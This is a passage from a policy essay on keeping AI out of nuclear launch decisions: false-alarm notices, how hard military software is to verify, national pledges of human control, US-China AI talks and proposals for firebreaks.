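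A state could also declare which functions it bars AI from performing. For example, it could say that no machine-learning software can originate, authenticate or cancel an order to use nuclear weapons. A promise to keep "AI" away from "nuclear decisions" would be much less useful, because it could mean anything from a ban on automatic launch to a ban on chat tools at headquarters.

A state could tell its rivals more by describing how it tests and approves software. It might disclose that an outside office runs the tests, that crews take part and that approvals expire, while keeping the test cases secret. It would reveal the most by notifying them of any false alarm that AI caused or made worse.

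| Offer | What a rival learns | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Almost nothing about any system | Whether both sides sort the same examples in the same way |
| Functions closed to AI | Where the state says it does not use AI | Very little without access to the software |
| Test and approval procedures | How careful the state is, and roughly what its testers look for | Whether the description is detailed, consistent over the years and in line with published laws and budgets |
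| Notice of false alarms | That a system failed, when it failed and how forces reacted | Whether aircraft or missile units moved at the stated times |

The table lists the offers from least to most revealing. False alarms are also the easiest to check, at least when forces reacted, because a rival's own satellites may have seen the reaction. Procedures are harder to check, and closed functions are the hardest. Definitions need no checking because they make no claim about any real system.

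### Giving notice of a false alarm

The United States and Russia already have a duty of this kind under a 1971 agreement of unlimited duration. It requires each to notify the other immediately when its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement does not mention AI, but it could cover an error by a classifier because its wording refers to what a warning system detects, not how the system works.

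A notice about Curlew could be short: "At 06.10 our warning system wrongly reported a launch from your territory. Some bombers raised their readiness at 06.14 and stood down at 06.41. The cause was a software error, and we are correcting it." It omits the satellite, the score and the angle of the sun, so it doesn't reveal how to repeat the error.

The government could limit such notices to incidents in the most serious of the four grades suggested earlier, and only those the rival could have seen. Each notice would then explain an event that the rival might otherwise read as preparation for an attack. If an officer rejected a false track at her desk, the rival would have seen nothing, so a notice would calm no fears and might confirm that the rival's laser had confused the satellite.

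A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, although Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier. Governments may also stay silent when they are embarrassed. India and Pakistan agreed in 2007 to tell each other immediately about nuclear weapons accidents that could lead to war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and admitted it publicly only two days later. The agreement did not clearly cover a missile without a nuclear warhead, which is a good reason to settle definitions before an incident.

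### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Missile silos take a long time to build and stay where they are. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, the two countries exchanged data on their missiles and could check them with satellites and inspectors. Kimball proposes that the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain freeze their launchers at current numbers, which are below 800 each for the two largest arsenals, and argues that they could verify the freeze remotely.

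Satellite images cannot show which program a computer is running. Staff can copy software in seconds, remove it before inspectors visit and put it back afterwards. A program's role also depends on what it is connected to. Curlew is an aid to judgement when its score goes to an officer's screen, but it would become part of an automatic launch system if somebody connected that score to a missile.

Small violations also matter more with AI than with missiles. A country that declares 800 missiles and hides 8 more has 1% more than it admits, which hardly changes the balance. But a single hidden link between a classifier and a launch system makes a pledge of human control false. If one of a rival's 400 command computers has that link, inspectors who examine 40 at random have a 10% chance of picking it, and the rival could have disconnected the link the day before.

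### What warhead inspections can teach

Arms control researchers have worked for decades on the similar problem of how an inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object's radiation but shows the inspector only a green or a red light. Both sides must trust the device, so British and Norwegian researchers have experimented with designing one jointly.

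In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the detectors never record the secret. The object stands between a neutron source and a row of detectors. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a count that should bring the final reading to an agreed total.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another. The host preloads the first detector with a count of 700 and the second with 300. Both finish near 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design from the readings. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector will finish near 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about √1,000, or 32, so an excess of 150 is very unlikely to be chance.

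The host could try to preload the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead she already trusts, such as one she picked from a missile in service. A host that prepared one set for a fake has a 50% chance of escaping detection. Over ten tests, the chance falls to (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

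Inspectors of software could use random selection and yes-or-no answers as well. By comparing hashes against an earlier cryptographic commitment, they could confirm that a model is the one a state described a year ago, without seeing the model itself. But the warhead method relies on physics. It is very hard to build a fake that absorbs neutrons exactly as a warhead does, and a real warhead remains one after the inspectors leave. A computer that shows the right hash during an inspection can run a different program hours later, and the model file does not show where its output goes.

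To check a state's claims about its military AI, inspectors would have to examine a live command network, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival connect equipment to it, since the same equipment could be used for an attack. States will mostly have to judge each other by things that are harder to hide than software, such as whether exercises include people at every step between a warning and an order.

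### What the nuclear powers have said

Most official statements promise human control and nothing else. Kimball quotes the main ones, including the US and Russian reports for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five countries as nuclear powers.

| State | What it has said | Does this cover the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | It will keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) | Yes |
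| Britain and France | They will keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use (2022, jointly with the United States) | Yes |
| Russia | "Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (May 2026) | Possibly, because the wording is broad |
| China | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) | No |

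The Russian statement is an advance because Russia had made no such statement by February 2025. The American statement shows that the Trump administration kept the pledge from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but it is weaker evidence about policy since June 2026, when NSPM-11 replaced Biden's memorandum.

India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so they had no reports to write for the conference. Neither appears to have made a comparable pledge. But they exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January, under an agreement not to attack those sites, so they are used to sharing sensitive information with each other.

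Nobody in this group has explained in public what the human must be able to see, ask or refuse.

### The UN resolution, the REAIM summits and the NPT conference

UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, deals specifically with AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to "adopt and publish national policies and doctrines" that keep such systems under human control and stop them from initiating a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The policies should do this by "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" the principle. This goes further than the statements in the table, which affirm the principle but don't describe a procedure. The resolution is a recommendation, so a state can ignore it without breaking any law.

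Broader talks on military AI have struggled to keep nuclear weapons on the agenda. Kimball notes that an early draft of the American-led Political Declaration on responsible military AI, from 2023, included the pledge of human control over nuclear use, but the published version does not. *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), from his own organisation, the Arms Control Association, missed this change and described the declaration as still recommending humans in the loop for nuclear decisions.

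The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Kimball credits them with important work but says they lack American, Russian and Chinese support. He also says their agenda is so broad, ranging from innovation to autonomous weapons, that it leaves little room for nuclear command. He calls the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in 2026 similarly inconclusive.

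The NPT conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. Kimball, who campaigns for disarmament, says the five nuclear powers forced out every passage that would have committed them to begin negotiating disarmament, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue".

In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear specialists met in Italy and issued an appeal from Rome. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) recounts that the appeal called on governments to prevent the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations, with help from AI developers and researchers. Kimball also argues that military officials in nuclear-armed states should have to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they limit the risks, and that independent auditors should check their practices.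 In his July speech, he suggested a standing group of government experts to receive the reports. He does not say who would choose the auditors. A national office could do the work with cleared staff, but a rival would have little reason to trust it, and foreign auditors would face all the obstacles described above.

### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have made the most diplomatic progress, though little of it concerns nuclear forces. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The first session took place in September during trade talks, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two delegations.

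After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a further exchange in November and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents", while the White House text refers to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence". President Trump prefers this term for AI in general, but most specialists use it for machines far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an error by a small image classifier could claim that the channel does not cover it because the classifier is not super intelligence.

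Neither government has published a threshold for sending a notice. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each would first need domestic rules that make its major AI companies report serious incidents. A warning centre would also need internal reporting rules, because a government can't pass on a fault that its own officers never reported. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Other specialists expected the channel to deal mainly with rogue AI agents and accidental cyberattacks.

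On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the third offer in the table above, although he was not talking about nuclear systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted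 in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so the understanding, as Bessent describes it, rules out automatic launch. The understanding is harder to apply to a missile warning, which does not start an operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

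On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin agreed to a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text, which has four short points. In the last, the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It does not mention AI or set a date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, but China still insists that the United States and Russia cut their much larger arsenals before it accepts limits on its own. China could agree to notices of false alarms without giving up that position, because such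 notices do not limit weapons.

The next session of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November and was being prepared under the trade talks, according to a report from Taiwan, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public account of its results was apparent by early December. Trade officials are poorly placed to pass on news of a false missile warning, which may have to arrive within minutes. The two militaries have a more suitable group for crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The governments could keep the general dialogue where it is and have military duty officers handle notices of warning errors.

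### Firebreaks and other proposals

The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are trying to turn the principle of human control into measures that a government could adopt. In a joint project described in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, they plan to write a menu of specific measures, test them in tabletop exercises on American forces, and then ask specialists on other nuclear states whether the measures would work there. The last step matters because a measure that suits America's 200 ageing NC3 systems may not suit China's newer and simpler network.

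In 2024 the Arms Control Association gave an example of a firebreak in which nuclear powers would keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, with a person required to carry information from one to the other. Kimball would go further by physically disconnecting early-warning AI from launch authority and banning AI from selecting nuclear targets. The ban would conflict with General Cotton's hope of producing options for a president in minutes.

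Physical separation would prevent a program from launching missiles by itself, but it would not have helped with Curlew's false alert at dawn, which people passed on at every step. The Association's second proposal deals with this better. The Association considers relying on AI premature even for spotting patterns in early warning, because developers have to train it on simulated attacks. It also wants new NC3 systems to reproduce the human checks in the old ones without adding unnecessary software.

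SIPRI's proposed safety and security standards for AI across the life of a nuclear weapon would give states something concrete to describe to one another. The Institute for Security and Technology has focused on how they would communicate, proposing CATALINK, a simple messaging system that leaders could use in a crisis even if ordinary networks failed. Its design would be open for every participating country to examine. It could carry a notice of a false alarm, but governments would still have to agree on when to send one.

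### Lies, copied methods and legitimacy

A state can lie in a declaration, and its rival knows this. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state really has closed its launch systems to AI. An honest state would certainly declare so, and a dishonest one would make the same declaration 90% of the time. The chance that the declaration is true is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

The declaration has barely changed the rival's mind. Suppose the state also invites foreign officers to watch exercises in which people carry every order, and that a dishonest state would manage this convincingly only 30% of the time. The rival's confidence that the state is honest then rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77%. Offers that a dishonest state would find difficult or expensive to make are therefore more persuasive than firm wording.

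A specific declaration has some value even if rivals cannot verify it, because people can hold a government to it in a way they cannot with "We maintain human control." Officers have to write procedures that match it, engineers who see a breach can cite a published rule, and a defector or a leak can expose a lie years later.

Openness can also help an attacker. If a state reveals that a single watch officer must confirm every alert, its rival learns whom to deceive or cut off. The state should disclose the rule but withhold the details. For example, it can say that people confirm every alert without saying how many, where they sit or what they look at. If the rule itself is the weakness, the state should correct it before describing it.

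American officials worry more about imitation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel, according to VOA, that China is close enough behind in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. That is a good reason to withhold a better classifier, or methods that would help a rival build one, but not a test of whether explanations are faithful or whether two sensors share errors. In the early 1960s American officials spoke openly about the coded locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would copy them.

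Opponents of nuclear weapons object that a pledge that a human will always decide can make nuclear use sound responsible as long as the right person orders it. The 2026 NPT conference lends this objection some support, because the United States and Russia offered assurances about human control at the same meeting where, on Kimball's account, they helped remove commitments to negotiate disarmament. Kimball, who rejects nuclear deterrence, still regards human control as necessary, though insufficient. The weapons will exist for years whatever diplomats agree, and a false alert could trigger their use before any disarmament treaty takes effect. Negotiators can partly answer the objection by stating in the text that the pledge does not make any use of nuclear weapons lawful or justified and does not count towards a state's duty to negotiate disarmament.
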